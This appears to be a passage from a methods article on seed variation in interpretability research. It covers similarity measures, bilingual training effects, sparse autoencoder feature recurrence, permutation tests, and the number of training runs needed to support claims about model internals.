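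They applied the test to BERT, an older language model from Google. They deleted principal components from the activations in its last layer, starting with those that carry the least variation. Before any deletions, a probe could tell whether a film review was positive with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Share deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
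|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA failed to detect the loss of most of the information the probe was using, because the few largest components dominate its score. PWCCA, which finds pairs of directions that correlate between two networks, detected the deletions soonest but was too sensitive to the seed. It rated layer 7 of one network as further from layer 7 of a network trained with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. Procrustes distance was a reasonable compromise.

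Two training methods may have produced different representations even if the CKA between them is as high as between two seeds. A low PWCCA score is weak evidence of a difference unless the researchers also report the score for two seeds. Some methods differ from each other by much more than two seeds do. For example, networks that learned an artificial language by predicting sentences differed this much from networks that learned it by judging them.

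Ding and colleagues also found that 100 BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds ranged in accuracy from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of tricky sentences. All three measures partly tracked these differences (correlations of 0.46 to 0.57). When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, the measures mostly failed to track differences between models on two other difficult tests (correlations of at most 0.24).

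### Adding a second language

In *Double Trouble*, one of the better-controlled studies of training and model internals, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 models, each with 310 million parameters and the same architecture, tokenizer and source of English text. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

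A bilingual model can't match an English-only model in both the amount of English and the total amount of training, so Mukherjee and colleagues made two comparisons. Every bilingual model got 1,500 training steps in English and 1,500 in its other language. One English-only reference got 1,500 steps to match the English, and another got 3,000 to match the total. They made each comparison once with the same English documents for both models and once with separate English documents.

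To compare two models, they used 3,000 common English words to find the rotation that best lines up the models' representations. They then took 1,000 other concepts and located each one along 50 contrasts, such as red against white or individualism against collectivism:

disagreement = average over concepts of |position in model A − position in model B|

gap = disagreement between English-only and bilingual − average disagreement between English-only seeds

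Keeping the test concepts separate from the words used to fit the rotation matters because two models can line up well on those words and still differ on others. Subtracting the difference between seeds removes the amount that retraining would produce anyway.

| Held equal | English documents | Median gap | Disagreement between English-only seeds (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Shared | 0.16 | 2.26 ± 0.18 |
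| Amount of English | Separate | 0.18 | 2.26 ± 0.18 |
| Total training | Shared | 0.53 | 3.20 ± 0.30 |
| Total training | Separate | 0.32 | 3.20 ± 0.30 |

The gap was above zero in all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four settings). It was present by the first checkpoint, after 500 steps, and on average it was largest in the middle layers. It remained when Mukherjee and colleagues used a more flexible alignment than a rotation. There was almost no gap in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. A set of 100 physical terms, such as parts of the body, shifted at least as much as the culturally loaded concepts, so the change isn't specific to those concepts.

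The effect is small compared with the usual difference between seeds. With the amount of English held equal, the gap is about 7% or 8% of the disagreement between two English-only runs, and roughly one standard deviation of that disagreement. A single bilingual model would therefore be hard to distinguish from another English-only seed. The consistency across languages is better evidence, but the 32 comparisons reuse the same few English-only models, so one unusual English-only run could shift many of them in the same direction.

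Longer training also raises the measure by itself, from 2.26 to 3.20 between English-only seeds. When the amount of English is equal, the bilingual model has had twice as much training, which alone could account for a gap of 0.16. Matching total training instead rules out that explanation, but the bilingual model has then seen half as much English. The claim that a second language changes English representations held under each control separately. Training another group of models for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on something like computer code would apply both controls at once.

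Mukherjee and colleagues also report that different languages shift a concept in opposite directions, so "wedding dress" might move towards red with one language and towards white with another. They trained only one seed for each bilingual condition, so they did not test whether these directions come from the languages or from differences between individual runs.

### The same model, two dictionaries

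Feature dictionaries vary even when the model stays fixed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of a Gemini model that turns texts into vectors. At three dictionary sizes, they trained a second autoencoder with a new seed and matched features between the two when their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

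| Features in the dictionary | Found again with a new seed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As dictionaries get larger, the share of features that recur falls, but the number rises. Peng and colleagues argue that a small dictionary has room only for the most common features, which training tends to find with any seed, while a larger one also includes rare features. In a related test, common features were more likely than rare ones to have a match in every larger dictionary.

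With the largest dictionary, 45.5% of the features in one list had no counterpart in the other. Both lists come from the same underlying model, so none of those differences come from training it. This is a serious problem for inventories like the one of SimPO's effects, which compared features from separately trained crosscoders. Before attributing a missing feature to a training method, researchers should look for it in several dictionaries of each model. Even a feature that recurs may not be important, since Fujisawa and Kondo found features that recurred across seeds but had no detectable effect on the task.

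### How many runs are enough?

A permutation test shows how much a few runs can establish. Suppose three runs with a method have feature scores of 32, 33 and 34, and three without it have 27, 28 and 29. The averages differ by 5. If the method had no effect, the labels "with" and "without" would be arbitrary, and any way of dividing the six scores into two groups of three would be equally likely. The number of ways is

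6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

Only two of the 20 divisions give a difference of at least 5 in either direction: the actual one and the same division with the two groups swapped. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, the lowest this test can give with three runs per method.

| Runs per method | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
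| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore takes at least four runs per method, and four are enough only if all the runs with the method score higher than all the runs without it, or all score lower. Studies of internals often need more runs because they test many features. With four runs per method, about three of 100 independent features that the method doesn't affect would show this complete separation by chance. Correcting for 100 tests by dividing the threshold by 100 requires eight runs per method.

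A result can be convincing without a low p-value. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either harmless examples or a mixture containing harmful ones, with three seeds each. They described every sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences so that they could compare different versions of the model. They then measured whether fine-tuning had moved sentences about social groups closer to positive or to negative sentences, relative to the original model.

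The average shift was 0.270 after harmless training and −0.112 after training on the mixture, a gap of 0.38. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.013 and 0.024. The permutation test still can't give a p-value below 0.10, because it uses only the arrangement of the scores. A t-test also uses the size of the gap and would give a p-value far below 0.001, but it assumes that the runs roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with three runs. Even without that assumption, the gap is convincing because it is 16 times the larger standard deviation.

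The claim that the harmful mixture shifts this internal measure held up under the seed control. Jeliński and colleagues used the same training method for both groups and started all six runs from one Llama model, so the claim is about training data. The measure is better at detecting harmful data than at estimating how much there was, because most of the shift came between 0% and 10% harmful examples.

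Effects closer to the size of the seed spread are much harder to interpret. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied models pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They fine-tuned six models on five tasks, such as recognizing imagined movements, and compared each with a network of the same architecture trained from scratch on the same task data. They gave the network trained from scratch a learning rate ten times higher, because a shared rate would have left it undertrained. Across five seeds, pretraining helped on average in 23 of the 30 model-task combinations, but the gain was more than twice its standard deviation between seeds in only 5.

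Relying on one seed could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. For a model called LaBraM, on a task of detecting abnormally slow brain activity, pretraining lowered the score by 0.060 with one seed but raised it by 0.059 on average over five seeds. On that task, changing the seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets, so the differences between seeds reflect more than the randomness of training.

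Twice the standard deviation is a strict threshold for an average of five runs. But a less strict analysis, which compared the pretrained and untrained models seed by seed and corrected for the 30 tests, also left only five combinations. The results therefore support the claim that pretraining improves a few of these models on particular tasks, but not that it improves them in general.

Jeon and colleagues note that a rank test on five seeds can't reach significance for any single combination. The runs are paired, so labels can be swapped only within each pair. Five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625. With six pairs, it is 0.031. The same arithmetic applies when researchers train two copies of each of several base models, one with a method and one without it.

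### Models that are too expensive to rerun

Developers of frontier models rarely have several pretraining runs of the same recipe to compare, mainly because of the cost, but also because a second copy would have little commercial use. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters in PolyPythias because they had limited computing power. They also mention ten 7-billion-parameter models that another group trained with different seeds, but that group didn't release the checkpoints. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 once takes over a thousand times as much compute as one run of the largest PolyPythias model.

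Researchers can still repeat the stages that take less compute. They can establish what the method does to one base model by doing several post-training runs from it, with and without the method. Rerunning the end of pretraining as well would capture more of the variation, and the study of six versions of one model that got different data at that stage shows that this is practical. Retraining probes and dictionaries with new seeds takes little compute by comparison, so even a study of a single frontier model can include it.

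Small models can provide a rough estimate of the spread between seeds. PolyPythias partly supports this, because its learning curves were similar across model sizes. But both outliers appeared at the largest size, so an estimate from the smaller models alone would have been too low. Models from different developers can also serve as repeated tests of a method, if researchers count model families instead of individual releases and accept that the recipes differ in other ways.

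If none of this is possible, the researchers can limit the claim to the model they studied. Sofroniew and colleagues needed only one Claude Sonnet 4.5 to show that its emotion activations changed between the base and post-trained versions. They would need more runs to show that repeating the post-training would produce the same changes.
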